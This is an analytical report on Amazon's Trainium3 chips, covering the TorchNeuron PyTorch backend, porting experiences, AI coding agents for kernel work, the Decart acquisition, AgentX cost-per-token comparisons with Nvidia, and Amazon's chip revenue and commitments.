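Even in eager mode, TorchNeuron has to compile a version of an operation the first time that operation runs on data of a new size. It then saves that version. A program that handles text of 1,000 different lengths could need up to 1,000 versions of some operations. Developers often avoid this by padding the text to a few standard lengths, though this wastes some arithmetic.

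Companies that adapted their code to Trainium a year ago may also have to adapt it again because of the change. AWS describes TorchNeuron as "an entirely new native PyTorch backend". PyTorch 2.9 is the last version that works with the old method on Trainium, and AWS will stop supporting that method for inference on Trainium2 and Trainium3 in the next Neuron release.

### What can still fail

AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?* describes several things that can go wrong after a developer changes the device name. The table lists them along with the problem of CUDA kernels.

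| What the program contains | What happens on Trainium |
|---|---|
| An operation that Neuron lacks, in eager mode | The server's ordinary processor does it instead, and the developer gets a warning |
| An operation that Neuron can't translate, in a compiled model | Compilation fails |
| A choice that depends on the data, in a compiled model | PyTorch splits the model at that point, and the model gives correct results but may run more slowly |
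| 64-bit decimal numbers | Trainium uses 32-bit numbers instead |
| A custom kernel written in CUDA | The kernel doesn't run, and someone has to rewrite or replace it |

A missing operation can slow a program down considerably even if the program still works. Suppose the operation would take 1% of the running time on an accelerator but takes 200 times as long on an ordinary processor. The whole program then takes about three times as long. The developer has ported the model, but it runs too slowly to justify paying for a rack.

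The switch to 32-bit numbers rarely matters for language models, which mostly use 16 bits or fewer, but it can matter in scientific work. For example, adding 1 to 100 million in 32-bit floating point gives 100 million, because the format can't store enough digits to hold the exact sum.

Small differences between chips can also change a result. Until the October release, Neuron handled some whole numbers differently from PyTorch on an ordinary processor. A signed 8-bit whole number can't be larger than 127. When a program tried to store 300 in one, Neuron gave 127, while PyTorch started again from the bottom of the range and reached 44. A developer who ran into this might have spent days looking for a mistake in code that worked elsewhere.

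AWS tests Neuron's operations against PyTorch's test suites and publishes the results with each release, so a company can check for gaps before porting its software. A company with an unusual model has more to check. For example, AWS lists only DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 as supported for training mixture-of-experts models.

### SemiAnalysis's trial and Reactor's port

The best outside evidence on training comes from SemiAnalysis, whose engineers tried TorchNeuron on Trainium3 racks for a couple of weeks before publishing their account on October 23. They used it with TorchTitan, a PyTorch library for training large models.

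Chen and Patel call the experience "great" and expect the new approach to bring Trainium3 more users. They also consider Amazon's profiler, the tool that shows where a program spends its time, much better than Nvidia's or AMD's. But they ran into "a couple of bugs" and judge the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

A couple of bugs in two weeks is reasonable for a test version. An ordinary company would probably have more trouble, though, because SemiAnalysis's engineers test accelerators for a living and know people at Annapurna who can explain unexpected results.

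Five weeks later, Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis sounded much more confident, writing that Trainium's software had once been a "humongous challenge" but no longer was. They were writing about inference, where they found Trainium3 competitive with Nvidia's chips on cost. The two opinions are consistent if serving a model is easier than training one, which it usually is. A company that serves a model can spend weeks tuning it and then run it for months. Researchers who train models keep changing the design, and any change may require an operation that Neuron lacks or handles slowly.

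Inference software is improving quickly too. The October release let Trainium serve up to 2.5 times as much output from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B model as the August release did. This progress should benefit anyone buying in 2027, but it also means that some customers using the August software were getting only 40% of the output the same chips could produce with better code.

Reactor, a start-up that runs AI-generated video worlds in real time, began moving a model to Trainium for its own business in March 2026. TechSpot reports that Reactor's engineers had the model running within a couple of months, with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI agents. Co-founder Bryce Schmidtchen said the surprise was "how quickly it's improving", and that the company now had a "playbook" for the next port.

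Reactor's work took two months, much longer than changing one word would take. But Reactor started seven months before TorchNeuron's public release, so the same job might take less time now. Reactor also had more help than most companies would get. According to Amazon's *Reactor emerges from stealth*, AWS is one of Reactor's strategic partners and its preferred cloud provider, so Amazon had a reason to send engineers and Reactor had a reason to be patient.

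Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware. It may have moved only one model so far, with others to follow, or it may have found that moving the rest isn't worth the trouble. The port shows that a small team can switch to Trainium, but TechSpot doesn't report how fast the model runs there or what it costs, so it's unclear whether a team should switch.

### Why sceptics still expect customers to stay with Nvidia

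TechSpot names Luminal's chief executive among the remaining sceptics in Bloomberg's November feature. Luminal makes compiler software for AI models, so its chief executive knows the problem well but also has a product to sell.

Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026) accepts that TorchNeuron removes an important obstacle. It argues that whether companies can switch will still depend on CUDA kernels, gaps in the test version and the costs of running the system.

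Custom CUDA kernels are the hardest part of this software to move to Trainium. PyTorch can send a standard operation to whichever chip the developer names, but a custom CUDA kernel is written for Nvidia GPUs. Companies tend to write custom kernels for the parts of a model that take the most time, so the code that can't be moved may be the code that most affects the model's speed. A developer can replace a kernel with standard PyTorch operations, but the model may then run too slowly to be useful.

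Amazon provides the replacements through its kernel library and NKI, and keeps adding to them. It also has support from Meta, whose director of PyTorch engineering, Jana van Greunen, said in the launch post that teams can use Trainium "without reinventing their workflows". She was describing what the design allows, not a test result.

Amazon says Odyssey uses 80% of Trainium3's computing power, which suggests that a small company can get good performance from the chip. The figure doesn't show how much engineering that took.

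Whether switching saves money depends heavily on how much a company spends on chips. Suppose porting a model to Trainium takes five engineers two months, at $300,000 a year each, and cuts the cost of running the model by 30%. The port costs $250,000. A company that spends $10 million a year on chips saves $3 million a year and recovers the cost in a month. One that spends $500,000 a year saves $150,000 a year and needs 20 months, by which time it may have replaced the model.

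This helps Amazon's plan for outside sales, because anyone who buys whole racks will spend a lot. But the calculation leaves out later costs. A company that keeps some Nvidia chips, as Reactor has, must maintain and test its software on both kinds of chip. It must also keep engineers who understand Trainium, and far fewer people have worked with Neuron than with CUDA.

### How coding agents change the cost

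Coding agents could weaken Nvidia's software advantage more than TorchNeuron does, because they can also help with custom kernels. In April 2026, AWS released free AI agents and skills (sets of instructions) for writing, debugging and speeding up NKI kernels (AWS, 2026). They work inside coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro. In August, AWS added a skill that moves a model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to Trainium's inference software.

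Porting suits AI agents because a computer can check much of the work. An agent can write a Trainium kernel for an operation that already exists in PyTorch, then run both versions on the same numbers and compare the outputs. If they match, it can measure the kernel's speed and try to make it faster. Amazon also provides a simulator that runs kernels on an ordinary processor, so an agent can catch many mistakes before it uses a Trainium chip.

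If agents reduced the port in the example from ten months of engineers' time to one month, it would cost $25,000 plus the agents' computing. The company with the $500,000 chip bill would recover that cost in about two months instead of 20. Large customers would gain less, because even the ten-month port would pay for itself almost immediately. Agents would therefore help most in making Trainium practical for companies that could never have justified a team of kernel engineers.

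People would still have to test the result. A kernel can match the original on a thousand samples but fail on an unusual one, and a small numerical difference can build up over weeks of training. Agents may also be better at CUDA than at NKI, because programmers have published far more CUDA code for AI models to learn from. Amazon's skills should narrow that gap by giving agents instructions written for Trainium.

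Agents can also tune kernels for Nvidia's GPUs or port a model to Google's TPUs. Nvidia would lose some of the protection that years of CUDA code have given it, but customers who leave could go to any of several chip makers.

### The Decart deal

On November 23, 2026, Amazon also announced that it would acquire the technology behind the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS) and hire the three founders of Decart, an Israeli start-up, along with its researchers and engineers. Decart is best known for models that edit live video and generate interactive worlds. DOS, the software underneath, makes models run faster and helps them move between Nvidia, Amazon and Google chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Buys Decart's AI Chip Optimization Tech in $7.5 Billion Deal*.

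The price of the Decart deal is less certain than many headlines suggest, because Amazon did not disclose the terms. *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn* (Dina, 2026) and other reports give the same figure, which Faisal traces to a Bloomberg report citing one unnamed person.

At that price, Decart would cost Amazon about 12 days of its planned 2026 capital spending. The purchase would roughly pay for itself if DOS made $75 billion worth of Trainium systems 10% more productive. A gain of that size is plausible for software that is changing so fast, but nobody outside the companies appears to have published a measurement of DOS's effect on Trainium's performance.

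i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also been in advanced talks but walked away, and that Nvidia declined to reopen its own negotiations. Anthropic's interest suggests that a company with some of the best kernel engineers in the industry saw value in DOS. Nvidia's refusal is harder to interpret. The company may have thought the price was too high, or may not have seen a tool for moving software between chips as much of a threat.

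The deal still needs regulatory clearance (Peddie, 2026, *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium*), so Decart's engineers may have only part of 2027 to prepare software for the first outside buyers. Amazon will also have to decide whether to keep the versions of DOS for other companies' chips. If it does, a customer could use DOS to move from Nvidia to Trainium and later from Trainium to a Google TPU. Without those versions, buyers who already own a Trainium rack will have one less way to move their software to other chips.

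## Is Trainium cheaper than Nvidia's chips?

Trainium3 costs Amazon less to own than Nvidia's GB300 would, and in a November 2026 test with AI coding agents it processed about twice as many tokens per dollar. An outside buyer would get only part of that advantage, because Amazon would add a profit to the price. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, appears well ahead of Trainium3 on cost.

### Four ways to compare cost

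People who call Trainium cheap may have any of four measures in mind.

| Measure | How to work it out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip | Price of the hardware divided by the number of chips | How much work each chip does |
| Price per unit of peak computing | Price of a chip divided by its top speed | How much of that speed a program can use |
| Rental price | What a cloud company charges per hour | What the chip costs to own |
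| Cost per token | Hourly cost of owning a chip divided by the tokens it processes in an hour | Any kind of work other than the one tested |

Cost per token is the most useful of these measures to a company that serves AI models. Its calculation starts with the total cost of ownership (TCO), the cost of buying, housing, powering and running hardware over its life. Analysts usually divide the TCO by the hours in that life to get an hourly cost. If a chip costs $2 an hour to own and processes 10 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost 20 cents.

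A low purchase price doesn't guarantee a low cost per token. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* compared AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's chips and found Nvidia's up to five times cheaper per token when each user received 150 tokens a second. Even free AMD chips would not have closed the gap, because a slow chip still takes up space and uses electricity.

The cost per token also depends on how fast each user receives tokens, so a comparison of two chips is only fair if that speed is the same for both. In one setup described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. If each GPU costs $2 an hour, the cost of a million tokens would rise from 9 cents to $2.78.

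### What the $20,000 to $25,000 estimate means

SemiAnalysis estimates a Trainium3 chip at $20,000 to $25,000 and a comparable Nvidia GB200 at about $53,000, TechSpot reports. Amazon has not announced a selling price, and the Trainium3 figure is more likely to be what the hardware costs Amazon than what buyers would pay.

SemiAnalysis's estimates of hourly cost support this. They are for hyperscalers, very large cloud companies that buy in bulk. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* lists $1.86 an hour for a GB200, and the firm's figure for Trainium3 is $1.05. Amazon is the only hyperscaler that owns Trainium3 chips. Spread over five years, the GB200's $53,000 comes to $1.21 an hour, and $22,500, the middle of the Trainium3 range, comes to 51 cents. That leaves 65 cents an hour for the GB200's electricity, building and other costs, and 54 cents for Trainium3's.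 These amounts are plausible for two chips that need similar housing.

The estimates probably include each chip's share of the cost of its server. Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module with two GPUs, but $53,000 fits the hourly cost much better if it is the price of one GPU.

Speed accounts for much of the difference in price. Trainium3 can do 2,517 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and a GB200 can do about 5,000 trillion. Nvidia sometimes advertises twice that speed, but that figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut that works only when half the numbers in a grid are zeros in a set pattern.

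| | Trainium3 | GB200 | Trainium3's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated price per chip | $20,000 to $25,000 | $53,000 | 53% to 62% |
| Price per trillion 8-bit operations a second | $7.95 to $9.93 | $10.60 | 6% to 25% |
| Price per terabyte a second of memory speed | $4,080 to $5,100 | $6,625 | 23% to 38% |

Trainium3 does better on memory speed, which limits decode, but worse on 4-bit arithmetic. A GB200 is twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, while Trainium3 runs both at the same speed, so Trainium3 costs at least 50% more per unit of 4-bit computing.

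### Why rental prices are a poor guide

Rental prices include the cloud company's profit and depend on how scarce a chip is. GMI Cloud, which rents out Nvidia chips, lists the GB200 from $8 an hour and the B200, which uses the same generation of GPU, from $4. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 costs a hyperscaler only 8% more per hour to own than a B200, so most of the difference in rent must come from something other than the cost of owning the chip.

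Trainium's rental price is even harder to interpret, because only AWS rents out the chips and it can choose how much of its savings to pass on. The rental price would therefore be of little use in estimating what an outside buyer would pay.

### How the AgentX test worked

The best evidence on cost per token comes from AgentX, a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents on each system. SemiAnalysis added it to InferenceX, its public set of inference benchmarks, in August 2026.

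A coding agent works in many short steps. It might read a file, run a test, and then send the whole conversation and the result back to the model. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first data set came from 393 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code that users had shared. The median request had about 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. In about 44% of sessions, the agent started other agents to help.

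Most of the input repeats what the model processed a step earlier. If the server still has the KV cache, its record of the conversation so far, it only has to process the new part. SemiAnalysis calculates that a perfect cache would cover 99.2% of the input in the median case, leaving about 1,100 of 142,000 tokens to process. A system therefore needs to store and move caches efficiently to do well on AgentX.

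The November test used GLM-5.2/5.3, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The systems ran it with 4-bit numbers on vLLM, a free program for serving models. Faisal lists the competitors as Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 and B300 systems and AMD's MI355X.

Faisal describes the Trainium3 system as an UltraServer with up to 144 chips, but the test may have used a smaller one. Chen and colleagues call the system "Trainium 3 PDS", a name that *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) uses for an air-cooled version with 64 chips in two racks. That version would suit a buyer with an older building, because air-cooled racks don't need water pipes.

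### The result

Trainium3 processed about twice as many tokens per dollar as the GB300 at every speed reported. In each case, about 90% of requests reached or exceeded the speed in the table. The last column is each lead divided by 2.2, the ratio of the hourly costs ($2.31 for the GB300 and $1.05 for Trainium3).

| Tokens a second for each user | Trainium3's tokens per dollar, compared with the GB300 | Trainium3's tokens per chip, compared with the GB300 |
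|---|---|---|
| About 140 | 1.98 times | 0.90 times |
| About 190 | 2.18 times | 0.99 times |
| About 250 | 2.28 times | 1.04 times |
| About 350 | 2.01 times | 0.91 times |

Trainium3 and Nvidia's GB300 were about equally fast per chip, and Trainium3's advantage came from costing less than half as much per hour. The 4% in the headline of EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) is Trainium3's lead in tokens per chip at its best point. At that same point, Trainium3 produced 2.28 times as many tokens per dollar.

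The size of the lead is uncertain because the hourly costs are estimates, drawn from a cost model and from price surveys that SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* dates to July 2026. If a Trainium3 chip really cost Amazon $1.40 an hour, the largest lead would be 1.71 times.

The chips' equal speed is surprising because Trainium3 has half the GB300's peak 8-bit speed and about 60% of its memory speed. Good engineering at Amazon may partly explain this. Faisal reports that SemiAnalysis credits the way Amazon spreads a model's experts over many chips, and Chen and colleagues also credit the chip's design, including how it reads memory.

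But the GB300 may also have been running well below its potential, because Nvidia's results on this benchmark can improve quickly as engineers tune the software. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* shows that, on the same GLM model, the cost per token fell 53% on Nvidia's B200 from a result dated October 2, and 21% on the B300 from one dated October 12. If the GB300 improved as much as the B200 did and Trainium3 stayed the same, Trainium3's best lead would shrink from 2.28 times to 1.07 times. Trainium's software is improving quickly too, so the lead could shrink or grow.

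Trainium3 took longer than Nvidia's GB300 to start answering. EconoTimes reports that, at peak performance, 90% of requests got their first token within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and within 1.8 seconds on the GB300.

This delay matters for agents because they wait for a first token at every step. One of the slower requests, with 444 tokens of output at 250 tokens a second, would take about 3.6 seconds on the GB300 and 6.3 on Trainium3. An agent that made 100 such requests one after another would finish four and a half minutes later on Trainium3. Most requests get their first token sooner, so the difference would usually be smaller. Chen and colleagues consider Trainium3 "very competitive" on total time per request, but they agree that its time to first token needs work.

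### Amazon's part in the test

Amazon itself submitted the Trainium3 results on November 25. SemiAnalysis calls them an "official preview" that may change as it continues to check them, Faisal writes. Annapurna's engineers also helped check the experiments.

Amazon had a strong incentive to tune its system for this one model, so a customer with a different model may not get the same result. However, Nvidia also submits its own results to the benchmark, and a chip's designers are often the only people who know how to get the best performance from it. SemiAnalysis publishes the logs and accuracy checks for every data point, so outsiders can check whether a system gained speed by giving worse answers. The cost estimate is the unusual part, and outsiders can't check it in the same way.

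### Nvidia's response

Nvidia does not seem to have replied directly to the Trainium3 result, but its reaction to Google's result a few weeks earlier suggests what it might do. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had remarked on a podcast that rival chip makers weren't using InferenceX to show what their chips could do. Google then submitted results for its TPU, which beat Nvidia's GB300 on one model. According to *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026), Nvidia put engineers and AI agents to work on its software at night and at weekends. Nvidia's first new submission was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than the TPU across most of the range, although Shan and colleagues think it could eventually regain a slight lead on some comparisons.

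Nvidia's stronger argument is that the GB300 is no longer its best product. Chen and colleagues found Trainium3 better per dollar than every other accelerator except Vera Rubin. Faisal reports that, by Nvidia's own numbers on the same dashboard, Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3.

In August, Koparkar (2026) reported a much bigger gain on Nvidia's blog, in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*: Vera Rubin cut the cost per token by up to 35 times compared with the GB300. That result was for a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. If Vera Rubin is 3.3 times better than Trainium3, and Trainium3 is about twice as good as the GB300, Vera Rubin would be around seven times better than the GB300. "Up to 35 times" probably describes a speed at which the GB300 performs especially badly, so the smaller figure is a safer guide.

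### What would change for an outside buyer

The AgentX comparison uses Amazon's cost for Trainium3 but the price Nvidia charges its customers. Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's typical gross margin at about 75%, so about $25 of every $100 in sales goes on making the product. Amazon pays no such margin on Trainium. It does much of the design work itself and bargains hard with the companies that do the rest, so they make less profit than Broadcom, a larger chip designer, makes from similar work.

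This comparison is the right one for Amazon when it chooses between installing Trainium and buying from Nvidia, but an outside buyer pays a profit margin to whichever company it buys from.

Google's TPU shows how much the gap between internal costs and customer prices can matter. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reported that the TPU had up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's chips in an earlier inference test. 卜, in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地，Ironwood每美元性能最高领先B200 50%*, puts the lead over the B200 at 50.4%, or 76.7% using Google's internal costs. The difference implies that a TPU costs an outside customer about 17% more per hour than it costs Google. If the same were true of Trainium3, its largest lead over the GB300 would fall from 2.28 times to about 1.94.

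Amazon could charge a much higher markup than that. The table shows what would happen to the lead under these assumptions:

- The hardware costs Amazon $22,500 per chip and lasts five years.
- Everything else costs 54 cents per chip-hour, whatever the markup.
- The GB300 still costs $2.31 an hour, and both systems perform as they did in November.

| Amazon's markup | Price per Trainium3 chip | Cost per hour | Lead over the GB300 at 250 tokens a second | Lead at 140 tokens a second |
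|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $22,500 | $1.05 | 2.28 times | 1.98 times |
| 50% | $33,750 | $1.31 | 1.83 times | 1.59 times |
| 100% | $45,000 | $1.56 | 1.53 times | 1.33 times |
| 200% | $67,500 | $2.08 | 1.15 times | None |
| 300% | $90,000 | $2.59 | None, 8% worse | None, 20% worse |

Nvidia's usual gross margin of 75% is equivalent to a 300% markup over cost. Amazon can't charge that markup on Trainium3 and still beat the GB300 on tokens per dollar. But it could sell each chip for twice its cost and still offer buyers a third to a half more tokens per dollar than the GB300. Amazon and its customers could then share the savings, as long as the GB300 is the alternative.

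Trainium3's lead would probably shrink further because a smaller buyer may pay more than Amazon for electricity, space and staff. If this adds 30 cents an hour to the cost of both chips, Trainium3's best lead with a 100% markup falls from 1.53 times to 1.45, because the same increase is proportionally larger for the cheaper chip. But a GB300 rack may well need more electricity per chip, which would make the drop smaller. Smaller companies also tend to pay Nvidia more than a hyperscaler does, which would help Trainium.

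Amazon's buildings are another advantage that buyers don't get with the chips. Patel and colleagues report that AWS cools its data centres largely with outside air. On the hottest days, such a building needs about 1.2 watts in total for every watt of computing, while many designs that rely on chilled water need 1.5. A 12-megawatt power supply could therefore support 10 megawatts of computing in the first building and 8 in the second. The owner of the second building would have the same lower capacity with Nvidia's racks, but would have to pay more than Amazon does to house each Trainium chip.

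How much the buyer uses the chips may matter more than any of this. SemiAnalysis's test measures systems while they are working, but an owner also pays for idle hours. If a company kept its GB300s busy 90% of the time but its Trainium3 chips only 60%, perhaps because some of its software wasn't ready for Trainium, Trainium3's lead of 1.53 times would fall to 1.02. The company would also have to pay to move that software.

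These calculations all use the GB300, but a company buying in late 2027 would more likely be choosing between Trainium and Vera Rubin. If Nvidia's figure of 3.3 times is right, Trainium3's tokens would be about 1.7 times as expensive as Vera Rubin's even if Amazon gave the chips away, because the other costs would still be 54 cents an hour.

Trainium4 has a better chance of competing with Nvidia on cost. AWS now aims to give it five times Trainium3's memory speed, up from a target of four times in 2025. If Trainium4 processed five times as many tokens as Trainium3, each chip could cost up to about $1.59 an hour to own without exceeding Vera Rubin's cost per token. If it processed only four times as many, the limit would be about $1.27. Either amount would have to cover the hardware, Amazon's profit, and the buyer's electricity, building and staff.

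## How large is Amazon's chip business?

Amazon's chip business had a run rate of more than $25 billion in mid-2026, all of it from chips that AWS rents out. Jassy has estimated that the figure would be about $50 billion if the business sold each year's chips to AWS and other companies. Neither figure includes actual revenue from outside sales, which haven't started.

### The run rate since February

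A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing business it is higher than the past year's revenue. Amazon reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and multiplied by four to get a run rate of $184 billion. AWS's sales over the twelve months to September were about $161 billion, because sales were lower in the earlier quarters.

| When in 2026 | Run rate | Products included |
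|---|---|---|
| February | Over $10 billion | Trainium and Graviton |
| April | Over $20 billion | Trainium, Graviton and Nitro |
| July | Over $25 billion | Amazon's "chips business" |
| October and December | $25 billion or more, in news reports | The same business |

Jassy said in Amazon's *AMZN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the chip business had grown nearly 40% from the previous quarter, so a run rate of $20 billion would have been a little over $14 billion three months earlier. The business therefore did not double between February and April. The figure Amazon gave in February left out Nitro, which probably explains much of the gap between it and $14 billion.

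The run rate also seems to have stopped growing after July, but it may have grown without reaching a new round number for Amazon to announce. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026) still gave $25 billion after the third-quarter results, and 金融界 gave "above $25 billion" in December. In July, Amazon (2026) said the business was growing by at least 100% a year, or about 19% a quarter. At that rate, it would have been just under $30 billion in the third quarter.

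It is unclear what Amazon counts as chip revenue. A customer who rents a Trainium server also pays for the building, the electricity and the network. Revenue from Nitro is even harder to separate, because every EC2 server uses it, including those with Nvidia chips. Amazon presumably assigns part of each rental fee to its chips, but it hasn't explained how, and a different method could change the total by billions of dollars.

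In its July results, Amazon also put AWS's AI business above $25 billion. Adding the two figures would count Trainium rentals twice, and the $50 billion total would be unrelated to Jassy's estimate.

In April, AWS's AI run rate was just over $15 billion, including rentals of Nvidia chips. Trainium must have brought in less than that, so Graviton and Nitro probably accounted for at least $5 billion of the chip business's $20 billion.

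### Where the $50 billion comes from

In his April letter, Jassy said the $20 billion run rate was "somewhat understated" because Amazon earned money from its chips only through EC2. He wrote that a stand-alone company selling the chips "produced this year" would have a run rate of about $50 billion. The $50 billion figure covers the same three product lines.

The two figures differ mainly in timing. A chip seller records the whole price when it delivers the chip, while AWS records the rent over the five or six years the chip is in use. Suppose a chip rents for 30% of its selling price each year for five years, and production doubles twice and then levels off.

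| Year | Value of chips made that year | Rent from all chips in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $9 billion |
| 3 | $40 billion | $21 billion |
| 4 | $40 billion | $33 billion |
| 5 | $40 billion | $45 billion |

In year 3, the seller would report almost twice as much revenue as the renter, much as in Jassy's comparison, but by year 5 the renter would be ahead. The $50 billion figure is larger because Amazon is making many more chips each year, and the gap would close if production stopped growing. In practice, AWS collects rent even later because it pays for equipment 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers.

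Chip numbers allow a rough check of Jassy's $50 billion figure. Converge Digest (2026) reports that Amazon deployed more than 2.1 million AI chips in the year to spring 2026, over half of them Trainium. At $22,500 each, the middle of SemiAnalysis's estimate for Trainium3, 1.2 million chips would be worth $27 billion. Many were Trainium2 chips, which may well be worth less. Reaching $50 billion would therefore require a large contribution from Graviton and Nitro, much higher production in 2026, or a large profit margin on each chip. All of these are possible, but Jassy did not say what prices he had assumed.

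On the April call, he also said that Amazon now had one of the world's top three data-centre chip businesses, "as best as we can tell". If that ranking is based on the $50 billion figure, it counts AWS as a customer. AWS chooses between Trainium and Nvidia chips, but it isn't an independent buyer.

### The $100 billion projection

TechSpot concludes that Amazon's chip revenue could reach $100 billion by the time the first chips ship to outside customers. It bases this on Jassy's $50 billion figure and executives' statements that the chip business is growing by more than 100% a year.

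The figures are consistent if the $50 billion is the value of the chips made in 2026 and production doubles in 2027. They aren't consistent for rental revenue, which would have to grow about 150% a year to go from $25 billion in mid-2026 to $100 billion at the end of 2027. At 100% a year, it would reach $71 billion.

A rental run rate of $100 billion would also be a surprisingly large share of AWS's revenue. If AWS grows 40% a year, as Jassy expects in 2027 and 2028, its run rate will be about $280 billion at the end of 2027. Chips would then bring in more than a third of AWS's revenue, compared with about 15% in mid-2026.

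Even on Jassy's basis, the projection has a weakness, because TechSpot applies the growth of over 100% in rental revenue to the value of chips produced. The two can grow at very different rates. In year 4 of the example, rent rises 57% although production doesn't rise. To double production, Amazon would need far more chips from TSMC, and DeSantis has called supply the main challenge.

The $100 billion would include every chip that Amazon makes for AWS, so it is not a forecast of outside revenue either. Until outside sales begin, nearly all of Amazon's chips are for AWS. If other companies bought 5% of that $100 billion in chips, Amazon would take in $5 billion a year from them, which would fit Jassy's description of a multibillion-dollar business.

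### Over $225 billion in commitments

Jassy said on the April call that Amazon had more than $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium. Most of that appears to come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have each agreed to spend more than $100 billion with AWS, OpenAI over eight years and Anthropic over ten.

Amazon has not published the two companies' shares of the $225 billion. If both spent all the money in their AWS agreements on Trainium, they would account for about nine-tenths of the total. Their real share may be lower, because such agreements can also cover storage, ordinary processors and other services.

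AWS records revenue from customers' commitments only as it provides the service. Spread evenly, the two agreements would bring in about $22.5 billion a year, though payments will probably start lower and rise as AWS installs more chips. AWS first has to build the capacity, and the customers have to be able to pay for it. In his April letter, Jassy cited reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a revenue run rate approaching $30 billion. Each company's average annual payment to AWS would have taken a third or more of that, and both have other suppliers to pay. Amazon has not said whether they can delay or cancel, or whether they must pay for capacity they don't use.

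These are also commitments to rent chips, so they are not outside sales. Amazon (2026) describes OpenAI's commitment as about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity "through AWS infrastructure". That would be roughly 1.7 million Trainium3 chips if each chip and its share of the other equipment used 1.2 kilowatts.

On the same call, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked how much of AWS's backlog, its signed contracts for future services, came from customers other than the big AI labs. Jassy said the backlog had "reasonable breadth" and was $364 billion, not counting the new Anthropic agreement. That agreement would have raised it to at least $464 billion, with Trainium commitments making up nearly half, assuming the $364 billion included all the other Trainium commitments. By October the backlog had grown to $578 billion, according to 鲍.

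鲍 also reports that commitments to Trainium and Graviton had risen more than 20-fold in a year. The two big agreements, rather than a rush of new customers, could explain most of that increase. If commitments totaled $225 billion in October, they had been about $11 billion a year earlier, and adding $200 billion to $11 billion gives a 19-fold increase.

### Amazon owns part of its biggest customers

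Amazon is a large investor in both companies. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and in April it agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion. Amazon spent $39.8 billion on acquisitions, private investments and similar items in the first half of the year, up from $1.7 billion a year before, according to its cash flow statement.

This makes the commitments harder to interpret. Suppose Amazon invests $10 billion in a start-up, which then spends it all on renting Trainium. Amazon reports $10 billion in revenue, but it has only got its own money back, and it has paid for the chips and the electricity. It also owns shares in the start-up, which may become very valuable. The revenue doesn't show whether the start-up would have chosen Trainium if its money had come from someone else.

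The investments can't explain all of the demand, because they total at most $83 billion and the two agreements are worth over $200 billion. Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so its engineers can compare Trainium with the alternatives. A company that found the chip useless would be unlikely to commit to it for ten years just to please an investor, though it might well accept a chip that was slightly worse.

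Amazon's second-quarter net income of $62.6 billion included $53.4 billion in pre-tax other income, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. That was almost twice its operating income of $27.5 billion. Most of the gain was an increase in the value of the investments rather than cash, and none of it belongs in the chip run rate.

The stakes also concentrate Amazon's risk. If Anthropic's business went badly, Amazon's stake in it would lose value, and Anthropic might struggle to pay for the Trainium capacity that AWS was building for it. Amazon could rent those chips to others, but a downturn that hurt Anthropic would probably hurt other AI companies too.

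### Uber, Meta and the other users

In its July results, Amazon names Uber and Pinterest among the larger companies with commitments to Trainium, along with start-ups such as Poolside and TwelveLabs, but it gives no amounts for any of them. If OpenAI and Anthropic account for $200 billion of the $225 billion, all other customers make up about $25 billion. An order from a company like Uber is still useful evidence of demand for Trainium, because Uber's main business isn't AI and it can rent Nvidia chips from any large cloud company.

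Many more companies use Trainium without choosing it. Bedrock had over 125,000 customers in April and runs most of its inference on Trainium. A Bedrock customer picks a model and pays for the tokens, and AWS chooses the chip. This shows that Trainium can serve a large and varied business reliably, but it gives little indication of how many of those customers would want to own a rack.

Meta's commitment is to Graviton chips. Jassy said in April that Meta would use tens of millions of cores, the separate processing units within each chip. Graviton5 has 192 cores, so 20 million cores would take about 104,000 chips. Meta wants the chips for the parts of AI agents' work that don't need an accelerator.

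Graviton has a much broader customer base than Trainium. Amazon says 98% of EC2's 1,000 largest customers use it, although a customer with a single Graviton server would count. Amazon also said in July that revenue commitments for Graviton had nearly tripled in a quarter. Some of the growth in Amazon's chip business therefore comes from a product that doesn't compete with Nvidia's GPUs.

### What the chips save

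Jassy expects Trainium, "at scale", to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending compared with buying other companies' chips.

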